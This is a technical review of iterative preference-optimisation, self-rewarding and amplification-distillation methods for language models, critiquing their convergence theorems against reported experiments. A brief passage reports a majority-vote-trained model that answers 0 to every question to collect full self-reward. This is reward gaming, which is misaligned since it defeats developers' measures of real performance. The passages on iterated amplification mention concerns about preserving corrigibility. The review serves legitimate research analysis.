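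| Nash-MD | 56.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Mirror descent | 55.5 | 66.7 | 70.1 | 71.8 | 70.7 | 72.8 |
| MPO | 57.7 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 70.2 | 66.3 | 71.9 |
| Nash-MD, policy gradient | 53.3 | 53.4 | 54.3 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 55.2 |

EGPO was ahead from the first epoch. Its best policy won 53% to 54% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD's best policies and 52% to 53% with MPO's. These are small margins for a test on 100 prompts. MPO narrowly beat Nash-MD, and Nash-MD narrowly beat mirror descent, so the ranking in direct comparisons matches that of the theoretical rates.

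Zhou and colleagues call the preferences non-transitive because MPO beats Nash-MD directly but beats the reference policy less often than Nash-MD does. This isn't a cycle, because both methods beat the reference. The paper's direct comparisons between methods all fit a single ranking, so the experiment provides no evidence of the circling that last-iterate guarantees are designed to prevent.

A win rate against the reference also doesn't measure distance from equilibrium. In Munos and colleagues' text summarisation experiments, a policy trained only to beat the starting model did so 94% of the time but won 15% of comparisons with an ordinary RLHF model. The policy-gradient version of Nash-MD, which blended a little of the starting model into the opponent, won 60% of comparisons with that RLHF model. Munos and colleagues warn that they did not tune each method separately and that the two approaches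 used different preference and reward models.

Measuring the KL divergence of Zhou and colleagues' models from π_ref would partly test whether EGPO had reached equilibrium. At the penalised equilibrium, the win rate against π_ref exceeds one half by at least β times this divergence. An equilibrium policy with a 77.4% win rate at β = 0.1 can therefore be at most 2.7 nats from π_ref, so a larger divergence would rule out equilibrium.

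### MPO over three and four rounds

Wang and colleagues ran three rounds of MPO on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to make its answers safer. A separate model scored the answers for harmfulness, with lower scores being safer. The average score fell from 6.4 to −3.8 after the first round, −9.0 after the second and −11.4 after the third. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play reached only −4.2, about the same as one round of MPO. Updating the reference policy also gave better results than keeping it fixed, which they attribute to MPO approaching the original game's Nash policy. A simpler explanation is that updating the reference lets the policy move further from its starting point under the same penalty.

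Gains in general ability were much smaller. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model started with an average of 33.2 on six benchmarks and scored 33.8, 33.7, 33.8 and 34.0 after successive rounds of training. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the score on one reasoning test fell by 1.5 points over the four rounds. On another benchmark, MixEval-Hard, Wang and colleagues report improvement in every round and better results than PPO or iterative DPO.

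They also tested a version that subtracts the KL penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. They describe the two as theoretically equivalent, but after three rounds this version's harm score was −4.8, compared with MPO's −11.4. The comparison isn't exact, because this version's penalty weight was a tenth of MPO's.

### INPO and the need for exploration

All of these convergence rates assume that the preferences between responses are known, but in practice a developer can only estimate them by sampling and comparing responses. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li et al., 2026) constructs a game in which INPO almost never samples the informative responses. With high probability, INPO's duality gap stays above a constant until the number of samples is of order e^(1/(4β)). At β = 0.01, with 95% probability, three rounds of more than 200 million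 samples each would not be enough to bring the gap below that constant. At β = 0.1, the result rules out nothing. The game is also a worst case, and a pretrained model may already produce the informative responses fairly often.

Nan and colleagues' own method, ENPO, deliberately samples opponents that expose poorly tested parts of the game, and its theorem avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β. They compared a simplified version, DENPO, with INPO and with XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to iterative DPO. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with each method for three rounds of 20,000 prompts. The table gives averages over three training runs, with GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval 2 judge.

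| Method | Step η | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 28.6 | 36.4 | 6.64 |
| XPO | | 40.8 | 45.3 | 6.91 |
| INPO | 133 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 6.99 |
| INPO | 1,067 | 26.8 | 17.7 | 5.38 |
| DENPO | 133 | 44.3 | 50.7 | 6.93 |
| DENPO | 1,067 | 47.9 | 55.1 | 7.04 |

At the default step of 133, DENPO did no better than INPO despite its stronger guarantee. DENPO did better at larger steps, while INPO fell below the starting model at the largest one. The theorem doesn't cover any of these steps. At the penalty in DENPO's best run, β = 0.000625, the theorem sets η to about 0.00125, roughly 850,000 times smaller than the step Nan and colleagues used.

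The factor (1 − ηβ)^T shows why someone might choose such large steps. At INPO's default settings, ηβ is 1/3, so three rounds would remove 70% of the error if the formula applied. With a step of 0.33, the largest that even the loosened version of EGPO's theorem allows, three rounds at the same β would remove only 0.25%. A developer who wants visible progress in three rounds therefore has to leave the range where these theorems hold. Outside that range the formula is a poor guide, since it predicts that INPO's largest step should have removed 96% of the error.

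### Whether a better rate gave a better model

In small games with exact updates, the convergence rates predicted the results well. In Zhou and colleagues' language-model test, EGPO had the best rate and produced the best model, but implementation choices outside the theorems made a larger difference. Nash-MD and its policy-gradient version are designed to reach the same equilibrium, yet their best win rates were nearly 18 points apart, while EGPO led Nash-MD by less than five points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger gap to nested optimisation, but the two versions also sampled responses at different temperatures. A developer choosing among these methods for a short run would learn more from testing step sizes and sampling settings than from comparing convergence rates.

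## Models that reward their own outputs

Every method so far gets its preferences or demonstrations from outside the policy being trained. In self-rewarding training, one model writes responses, judges them, and trains on its own judgments. Yuan, Pang and colleagues proposed this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) because a frozen reward model can't improve during training, whereas a model that judges itself might become a better judge as it becomes a better writer. A 2026 theorem guarantees that repeated rounds overcome a weak starting model, but the guarantee covers only the model's confidence in its answers, not their quality.

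### The original experiment

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer out of five. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO at β = 0.1.

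| Round | Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Judge's agreement with people (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | supervised fine-tuning | 9.9 | 78.7 | 1,092 |
| 2 | DPO on 3,964 self-judged pairs | 15.4 | 80.4 | 1,552 |
| 3 | DPO on 6,942 self-judged pairs | 20.4 | 81.7 | 2,552 |

The model trained on its own judgments only twice, because the first of the three rounds usually attributed to this experiment was ordinary fine-tuning. The win rates are not adjusted for answer length, which more than doubled, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this increase may explain some of the gain. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

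The judge's improvement is the more interesting result, because the later rounds contained no new examples of judging. But the improvement was small, at three points of accuracy over two rounds. The test set has roughly 1,400 pairs of answers, so each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about one point.

Training also relied on other models. A separate chat model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared checkpoints every 200 gradient steps to determine when to stop. Claude 2 did not label any of the pairs, but its feedback helped prevent overtraining.

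### Longer runs and less reliable judges

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended the procedure to four rounds on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model and added a safeguard against responses growing longer. Plain self-rewarding reached length-controlled win rates of 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, so the gain in the fourth round was smaller than the sampling error. When the model also judged its own judgements and trained on the results, it reached 39.4% in the fourth round. This suggests that plain self-rewarding slowed because its judge had stopped improving, although one run of each method is limited evidence.

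In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), one version used written judgements and started from a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO. In its third round, its win rates with and without length adjustment fell by about three to five points. The experiment reused the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the drop.

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested smaller models and examined the judge directly. Models of about 7 billion parameters judged badly when asked for written scores, so in the main runs they used the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) as the reward, as in DPO. The table gives average accuracy on five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. The external reward model had access to the correct answers for the training questions, so its results are closer to an upper limit than to a fair comparison.

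| Model | Source of reward | Before (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | itself | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3 | itself, with CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3 | external | 80.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| Llama 2 | itself | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
| Llama 2 | itself, with CREAM | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
| Llama 2 | external | 49.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 |

Llama 2 got worse when it trained on its own rankings of its answers. When the external reward ranked them instead, its score rose by ten points, so the model could learn from its own answers.

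Wang and colleagues also compared how successive versions of Llama 3 ranked the same five answers to each prompt. After one round of self-rewarding, the new model reversed its predecessor's order for 61% of pairs. The two models agreed on both the best and the worst answer for only 3% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected from random rankings. Their remedy, CREAM, weakens the training signal when successive models' rankings disagree. It made the rankings far more consistent, but a weaker signal also changes the model less, so some of that consistency would appear even if the judgements were no more accurate.

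*CREAM* also contains a convergence theorem for plain self-rewarding with the log-ratio reward, in which the model picks the labels that minimise its current loss and then trains on them. The theorem shows that this process converges if each minimisation can be solved. It gives no rate and doesn't identify the limit, so it is compatible with Llama 2 losing nine points in two rounds.

### The condition number

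Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a more specific theory. They define the policy condition number of the model after t rounds as

κ_t = E[1/π_t(y*|x)]

where y* is the model's single most likely response to prompt x, and the average runs over prompts. If the model always gives the same response to each prompt, κ is 1. If it spreads its probability evenly over a million responses, κ is a million.

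Long answers make κ very large even for a confident model. If each token in the most likely response has probability 0.9, a 50-token response has probability 0.9⁵⁰, and κ is about 190. For a 200-token response, κ is about 1.4 billion.

The first theorem is a lower bound. For some difficult problem, any algorithm that uses n samples in a single round fails on a share of prompts of at least order

√(κ_0·log|Π|/n)

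where |Π| is again the number of policies in the model class. With 22,000 policies, 4,000 samples and κ_0 = 190, this share is about 70%, leaving out constants and logarithms. For the 200-token example, bringing the bound down to 10% would take about 1.4 trillion samples.

Here, the new policy fails if it gives its own most likely response at most half the time. Under that definition, the bound can't hold for every algorithm, because a policy that ignored the data and always answered "yes" would never fail. The bound makes sense under the definition in an earlier paper, *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024), where success means that the new policy has learned the starting model's most likely response.

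The second theorem covers T rounds of n pairs each. The share of prompts on which the final policy gives its own favourite response with probability 1 − δ or less is at most of order

(1/(γδ√n))·[1/√c + √κ_0/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability the model gives to its most likely response for any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. The second term in the brackets contains κ_0 and shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration removes the influence of a poor starting model, and present this as the reason self-rewarding works.

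### What the theorem assumes

The conclusion depends heavily on c. Because c is a minimum over all rounds, including the starting model, κ_0 is at most 1/c. The term that decays is therefore never larger than the term that does not, even after a single round, so more rounds can at most halve the bound.

A corollary in the same paper makes the problem easier to see. It says that the influence of the starting model becomes negligible once T exceeds a multiple of

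log(c·κ_0)/log(1 + √(nc))

Because c·κ_0 is at most 1, the numerator is zero or negative. By this formula no rounds are needed at all.

The proof assumes a minimum confidence of c in every round, which already implies that κ_t is at most 1/c. It then derives a limit of about 1/c plus some positive terms to show that κ doesn't grow out of control. The theory therefore assumes the stability it is supposed to explain. The remaining error also depends on the starting model, contrary to what Fu and colleagues say, because a diffuse starting model makes c small.

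The bound is not very informative about a short run, even taken at face value. Suppose n = 4,000, every prompt has a 50-token favourite answer with κ_0 = 190, and each token's only alternative has probability 0.1, which makes γ about 2.2. For δ = 1/2, the formula gives 0.40 after one round and 0.24 after three. The published statement also omits a factor of log(n|Π|/ρ), where ρ is the chance that the guarantee fails. At ρ = 0.05 this factor is at least 11, even for a class with only one policy, and including it puts the bound above 2 however many rounds are run. For 200-token answers, the second term takes about 2,700 rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial size.

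The theory also restricts the reward for a response to its log-probability under the current model. Yuan and colleagues used written scores, which can differ from log-probability. A model might rarely write an excellent answer but score it highly when it does, and training on those scores could then make that answer more common. When the reward is log-probability, an exact round can't make an answer more common unless it was already among the likelier ones. The theory therefore leaves out the mechanism that originally made self-rewarding appealing.

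Fu and colleagues say that the exponential decay matches experiments in which large early gains level off, and they cite Yuan and colleagues' experiment as an example. But the two self-judged rounds in that experiment added 5.4 and 5.1 points, so the gains had hardly leveled off.

### Where exact rounds lead

The limit itself is easy to calculate. With log π_t as the reward and π_t as the reference, the exact solution of each round is

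π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1 + 1/β)

In iterative DPO with a moving reference and a fixed reward, log-odds grow by the same amount each round. When a model rewards its own outputs, each round instead multiplies the log-odds by a constant factor, because the reward becomes more extreme along with the policy. At β = 1, this means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one. The table applies this to a prompt with two possible answers and to the two long responses above, again assuming that each token has one alternative.

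| Exact rounds at β = 1 | Two answers (%) | κ, 50 tokens | κ, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 40 | 194 | 1.4 billion |
| 1 | 69 / 31 | 1.8 | 12 |
| 2 | 84 / 16 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 96 / 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the theory's measure this training is very successful, since κ falls to almost 1 within two rounds. But if the minority answer was the right one, accuracy on that prompt has fallen from 40% to 4%. The damage may be hard to undo. Ten samples would contain the right answer 99% of the time from the starting model but only 32% of the time from the third-round model, so later training with a better judge would have far fewer correct answers to reinforce.

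The theorem also requires β to be at most of order 1/√n, which is about 0.016 for 4,000 pairs. At that value, one exact round turns a 60/40 split into odds of about 200 billion to one, so later rounds would change almost nothing. As with SPIN, training rounds in practice stop far short of the exact solution.

The model's most likely response may not contain its most likely answer. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, in thirty wordings with a probability of 2% each, and a wrong answer 40% of the time in a single wording. The wrong response is the most likely string, so one exact round at β = 1 cuts the share of right answers from 60% to 7%. In the limit, the policy always gives the same response to a given prompt, and neither this calculation nor the theorem uses human preferences to determine which one.

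### Sharpening

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can still be useful if its likeliest responses tend to be its best ones. Huang and colleagues call training towards these responses "sharpening". They accept that a model can't create new information, but point out that finding its most likely response can be computationally very hard, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy. Training can therefore make good responses easier to produce when the model already gives them a higher probability than other responses but still rarely samples them.

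The paper's simplest algorithm draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest probability under the starting model, and fine-tunes on it. It does this once, so the training target stays fixed. The number of responses the theorem requires grows in proportion to a coverage coefficient, which is the same quantity as κ_0. If κ_0 = 190, the theorem requires thousands of responses per prompt to limit failures to at most 10% of prompts.

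In practice, far fewer responses were enough. Huang and colleagues tested the selection step before any training, on several models and tasks with up to 50 responses per prompt, and the benefit usually levelled off at 10 or 20. One explanation is that a response can be good without being the single most likely string. Their paper includes a weaker version of the theorem, for responses that are nearly the most likely, which requires much less coverage.

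Fine-tuning preserved some of this benefit. The table gives the relative improvement in accuracy over the starting model's greedy answers, which it produces by picking the most likely token at each step.

| Model | Task | Improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.2 ± 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | ProntoQA (logical deduction) | 12.5 ± 1.1 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | GSM8K | 1.8 ± 0.6 |
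| Mistral 7B | MATH | 8.9 ± 5.6 |

These figures are somewhat flattering, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations where selection had already worked well and reported the best checkpoint of each run. They also found cases where choosing likelier responses reduced accuracy. In some, the starting model was poor at the task. In others, such as GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the likeliest responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning. A developer can check for both problems before training by sampling a few dozen answers to questions with known solutions and seeing whether the likeliest ones are right more often than the rest.

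### Rewarding the majority answer

Much recent work on self-reward concerns mathematics and science problems, where a program can extract the final answer. A common method samples many solutions and rewards those that reach the most frequent answer. Solutions that reach the same answer are counted together, even if they are worded differently.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when a model rewards its own outputs, the probability of its most likely answer goes to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues derive a rate of convergence in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). They assume that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises with every update, and conclude that each update multiplies the combined probability of all other answers by e^(−1/β).

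That rate applies to exact rounds. As the paper notes, a single gradient step goes only part of the way to the result of an exact round, and a probability that always rises could still level off below 1. At β = 0.1, the formula also implies that the odds would grow 22,000-fold per update, while real runs take hundreds of updates to go wrong.

In experiments on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training with majority voting at first matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, accuracy fell while the self-reward kept rising. The researchers tried five kinds of self-reward and tuned the settings of each, but nearly every run eventually degraded. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding a response's total probability led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition.

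They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, for 100 passes. In 22 cases, its greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. This is close to what the sharpening formula predicts for a single prompt.

The formula is less reliable across prompts. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had trained on majority votes for 846 steps. The model was asked for the mass of sugar in a solution and the maximum speed of a wheel. It worked out both correctly, then gave 0 as the final answer to each. All its samples agreed on 0, so it received full reward. The starting model's majority answer is very unlikely to have been 0 for both questions. If each prompt had its own parameters, training would have strengthened the starting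 model's majority answer to each, but in a network that shares weights, giving the same answer to every prompt is an easier way to make the samples agree.

Shared weights can also help. When He and colleagues trained a model on six problems where the self-reward mostly favoured wrong solutions, its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. They also found that training on small datasets avoided collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled, and looks for an explanation in whether the reward errors across a batch of problems have a component in common. On that view, unrelated errors may largely cancel out, while a shared one, such as always answering 0, would accumulate.

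*Co-rewarding* (2025) makes a shared mistake less likely to be rewarded by also polling the model on a rephrased version of each question. Its voting accuracy stayed stable in runs where the accuracy of ordinary majority voting dropped sharply. However, a model that answers 0 to everything would still be rewarded, because it would also answer 0 to the rephrased question.

The self-reward keeps rising through the collapse, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop training. A few hundred questions with known answers would be enough to detect when the collapse begins. Open-ended requests have no such answers, so the developer needs a judge from outside the loop, as Claude 2 was in the original experiment.

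## Iterated amplification and distillation

When a model trains on its own judgements, each round mostly strengthens preferences it already had. Iterated amplification, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed, is meant to get a better training signal from the same model by having a person use many copies of it to answer one question. It relies on an argument by induction rather than a convergence theorem. If the first model does what the person wants, and no round changes that, then every later model does too, however capable it becomes. Researchers have tested parts of this argument, mostly on toy problems, but have seldom run more than one full cycle with a language model.

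### One round

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. One person can make only a rough judgement. With several copies of a model X, the person can ask one copy to estimate construction costs and another to identify passengers whom a design would serve badly, then weigh the answers. This team is the amplified system, Amplify(H, X), where H is the person. Distillation then trains a model to predict the team's answer directly from the question, and copies of that model assist the person in the next round:

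X_{t+1} = Distill(Amplify(H, X_t))

The first model can be random. The person ignores its useless answers, so the first round is ordinary imitation of someone working alone.

Christiano and colleagues stress that the team of copies can be very inefficient, as long as it outperforms a single copy. If the team performs 10% better and distillation keeps 98% of its performance, each round improves performance by 7.8%. Three rounds improve it by 25%, and doubling it takes ten rounds.

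### The unbounded tree

Suppose each person consults two copies. With exact distillation, the first-round model imitates one person, the second a team of three, and the third a team of seven. A commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, gives the team size after n rounds as 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,023 people after ten rounds. As the rounds continue, the team becomes an unbounded tree of people consulting one another. Christiano calls this limit HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH" (Christiano, 2018).

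Each exact round adds one level to the tree. If a question requires a tree with four levels of people, counting the person at the top, the model can't answer it reliably after three rounds but can after four, and a fifth doesn't help. So the model reaches its limiting performance on any question of limited depth after finitely many rounds, whereas a bound such as 1/√T only approaches zero as T grows.

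The infinite tree may not have a unique answer, however. A commenter on the HCH post points out that the definition of HCH probably has many fixed points, some of them strange. For example, if everyone repeats what the next person says, any answer is consistent with the definition. A finite run avoids this ambiguity because the people at the bottom of its tree answer without help.

Critics also doubt that a very large tree would preserve its members' good intentions. People who each see a small piece of a problem could together carry out reasoning that none of them understands, so none of them could notice if it was leading to harm. Christiano accepts that well-meaning parts can add up to a harmful whole, and hopes to add capability in steps that avoid this. In *Prize for probable problems*, he paid critics for the best objections. The largest award listed, $5,000, went to a discussion of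 how hard it is to learn corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, in small pieces. Christiano and colleagues defend the scheme by pointing out that human organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of a model have no office politics.

Most of this dispute concerns enormous trees. A three-round run with two assistants per person imitates only seven people. They could probably follow each other's work, but they would fall far short of the capability that makes the limit attractive.

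### Whether errors compound

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* lists three conditions that seem necessary for the scheme to work. Distillation must preserve alignment, amplification must preserve it too, and at least some people must be able to solve arbitrarily hard problems by delegating. The last condition requires that people can break questions into easier ones. In practice, distillation will be imperfect, so someone must also catch errors before they compound.

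If each round preserves 98% of what matters, three rounds preserve 94% and ten preserve 82%. This assumes that every round loses a new 2% of what remains and that no later round restores it, which is a fair model if the flaws have separate causes and nobody notices them. For example, distillation might gradually lose the person's views on rare situations that never come up in training.

Errors can compound much faster when a team relies on several copies at once. Suppose every question after the first round splits into ten subquestions, one wrong subanswer makes the whole answer wrong, and distillation adds new errors to 2% of answers. The table compares asking each subquestion once with asking it three times and taking the majority answer, assuming errors are independent.

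| Round | Fixed 2% loss per round: total lost (%) | Subquestions asked once: errors (%) | Majority of three: errors (%) | Majority of three, 0.5% new errors: errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 20 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 89 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 100 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 13.2 | 100 | 100 | 0.6 |

With majority voting and 2% new errors per round, the first three rounds look better than they do with the fixed 2% loss, but the system fails completely by the seventh. Voting removes errors as fast as delegation multiplies them only when new errors stay below about 0.8% per round. A developer who stopped after three rounds could easily fail to notice whether the system was above or below that threshold.

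Voting works this well only if the errors are independent. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they are likely to share misunderstandings. Asking three times therefore mainly removes random variation between samples. A person who compares the answers with each other, or with outside facts, can catch some shared errors.

The next round can also correct mistakes without any voting. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, notes that a person takes part in every round. If the person can answer an easy question unaided, the new model is trained on the person's answer, even if the old model got the question wrong. Errors then accumulate with the depth of the question, not with the number of rounds. At 98% accuracy per level, accuracy on a question three levels deep would still be about 94% after ten rounds. This holds only if each distillation overwrites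 the old mistake.

A flaw that rarely affects the answers is harder to remove this way. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) therefore describes a version in which the amplified team also inspects the model during training, whenever there is a change in the model it is learning to imitate.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five algorithmic tasks, using a hand-written program in place of the person. The tasks were applying a permutation many times, evaluating chains of assignments, summing a function over a pattern of inputs, finding shortest paths in a graph, and finding the label of the tree containing a given point. For the permutation task, the program might split "where does this element go after 20 steps?" into two 10-step questions, with the second starting from the answer to the first.

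The program answered only enough requests, between 6,000 and 24,000 per task, for a second network to learn how it split questions and combined answers. Ordinary supervised learning, which trained on correct answers to the full questions, needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest increase in training steps and about twice the computation per question.

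The experiment ran four processes in parallel rather than in separate rounds. One recorded the program's decisions, another trained the second network to imitate them, a third generated answers from the current team, and the fourth trained X on those answers. To keep the target stable, the team used X's weights averaged over about the last 1,000 batches. Training began with small problems and moved to larger ones whenever X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly.

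The permutation task shows how separate rounds would differ. Without help from X, the program can handle two or three steps. Each exact round then doubles the range:

| Exact rounds | Largest number of steps solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 31 |
| 5 | 63 |

The task required up to 63 steps, so five perfect rounds would finish it. Christiano and colleagues drew the questions evenly from five ranges, so each round in the table adds an equal share of them, and a three-round run would fail on about two fifths. Continuous training goes through the same levels, but X can keep correcting its answers to easy questions while it learns harder ones, whereas in separate rounds the copies' mistakes stay fixed until the next distillation. Errors did compound somewhat in the measured results. At each level the team was slightly less accurate than X was one level down, because it needed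 several correct answers from X.

These results support the claim that the loop can be stable without an external reward. They don't test whether the loop preserves alignment, because the program had no intentions to preserve and always split the questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary and said that later versions would probably include feedback from people.

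### Tests of decomposition

The non-profit Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can jointly judge a claim. An expert read a film review and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, with supporting subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge then rated single steps without seeing the review, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true.

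| Argument shown to judges | Share of accepted claims that were true (%) | Share of true claims accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 100 | 8 | 55 |
| Claim and quotations | 82 | 36 | 65 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 91 | 42 | 69 |

The extra level of subclaims improved accuracy by only two claims out of 49, and Ought could not tell whether the two kinds of argument really differed. Ought also chose the acceptance thresholds after seeing the results, and three other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55% for arguments with subclaims. When Ought looked more closely at nine false claims that judges had accepted, it found that the judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight. This is discouraging for the scheme because people who see only their own step are badly placed to notice what is missing. Ought expected larger trees and better instructions to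 help.

This experiment used arguments at most two levels deep and involved no training, so it tested neither distillation nor repeated rounds. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists other projects on splitting up work, including one in which programmers collaborated on puzzles.

The research group EleutherAI gave nested arithmetic problems to GPT-3, an early language model. When the model solved them in steps, its accuracy was 66% at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three. When it answered directly, its accuracy was 15%, 4% and 2%. Decomposing the problems helped at every depth, but stepwise accuracy still fell quickly because one mistake could ruin the final answer. Current models make far fewer arithmetic mistakes, which would slow the decline without changing its cause.

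### Repeated cycles with language models

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) cites work from 2022 that combined the two steps by decomposing questions to answer them, then training the original model to give the improved answers directly. Experiments that repeat this cycle appear rare, and recent work with similar names or methods differs from Christiano's scheme in important ways.

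*LoOPSD* (2026) comes close to the amplification and distillation loop. It builds a stronger teacher from the current model by running some of the model's layers more than once, trains the ordinary model to match that teacher, and then searches for a new teacher. The cycle stops when repeating layers no longer helps on validation data, or after a preset number of rounds. But the amplification is extra computation inside one model, and no person directs it or splits the question into parts.

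*Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) gives results for up to four rounds of distillation. On competition mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 55.5% after supervised fine-tuning, then 58.6%, 61.2%, 62.1% and 61.0% after successive rounds. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds, and the final drop is small enough to be noise. Each round collects new attempts from the student, but the experiment doesn't test whether a team of copies can keep improving its own successor.

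The "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline in *SAGE-32B* (2026) uses a stronger outside model, from DeepSeek, to demonstrate difficult tasks. The student can therefore improve even if copies of it working together do no better than one copy alone. Iterated amplification assumes that they do better, and this is the assumption that most needs testing.

### AlphaZero and the win signal

AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves, are the best evidence that a loop of this kind can run for a long time. A network suggests promising moves, a search uses the network many times to look ahead and choose better ones, and the network is trained to predict the search's choices. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes the search as amplification of the network and the training as distillation. The process ran for hundreds of thousands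 of updates and produced superhuman players.

The network also learned to predict who would win, and the rules of the game determine the winner exactly. If the search overrated a position, lost games could correct the mistake. Christiano and colleagues say the main difference in iterated amplification is that it has no such external objective, and the only standard is how the person combines the answers.

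Critics illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go program that plays better with more thinking time, but only up to a point. If another network learns to imitate the result of the extra thinking and the process repeats without a win signal, no one can tell from the training when the play has stopped improving. Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like, but expects this to be good enough for the questions that matter. AlphaZero's success can't settle the disagreement because AlphaZero was trained with the win signal. The 2018 experiments had no such signal, but a program supplied perfect decompositions, which gave much of the same guidance.

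### Distillation without amplification

If the team does no better than a single copy, the loop reduces to a model training on its own predictions. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analyse this case for kernel regression, which fits a smooth curve to data as a weighted sum of basis functions. The first fit uses the real labels, and every later fit uses the previous fit's predictions as labels. Each fit finds the smoothest curve whose mean squared error on its labels is at most ε, and so multiplies every component of the labels by

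d/(c + d)

where d is larger for smoother components and c sets the strength of the smoothing. Rough components, which often contain most of the noise, shrink fastest. But the useful components shrink too.

Suppose a signal of size 1 has d = 1, noise of size 0.5 has d = 0.1, and c stays at 0.1. The error below is the squared distance from the true signal.

| Number of fits | Signal kept (%) | Noise kept (%) | Error |
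|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw labels) | 100 | 100 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 91 | 50 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 83 | 25 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 75 | 13 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 68 | 6 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 39 | 0.1 | 0.378 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

One round of self-distillation, the second fit, gives the best result here, and the limit is worse than the raw labels. In the theorem, c grows as the labels shrink, so the curve collapses to zero after a finite number of rounds. Mobahi and colleagues guarantee at least

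(‖y₀‖/√(Kε) − 1)/κ

rounds before this happens, where ‖y₀‖/√K is the root-mean-square size of the K original labels, and κ is the ratio of the largest d to the smallest. In their own example, with eleven noisy points from a sine wave and ε = 0.04, the numerator is about 3. The smoothness penalty makes κ at least several thousand, so the formula guarantees far less than one round. The example actually lasted three rounds before collapsing, with the fit improving at first and then becoming too smooth.

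Mobahi and colleagues found the same rise and fall in image classifiers when they ran more than ten rounds of distillation on two standard datasets. Earlier studies had stopped after one or two, too soon to see the decline. Stopping a single training run early at the same training error did not reproduce the effect, so repeated distillation is not just a form of early stopping.

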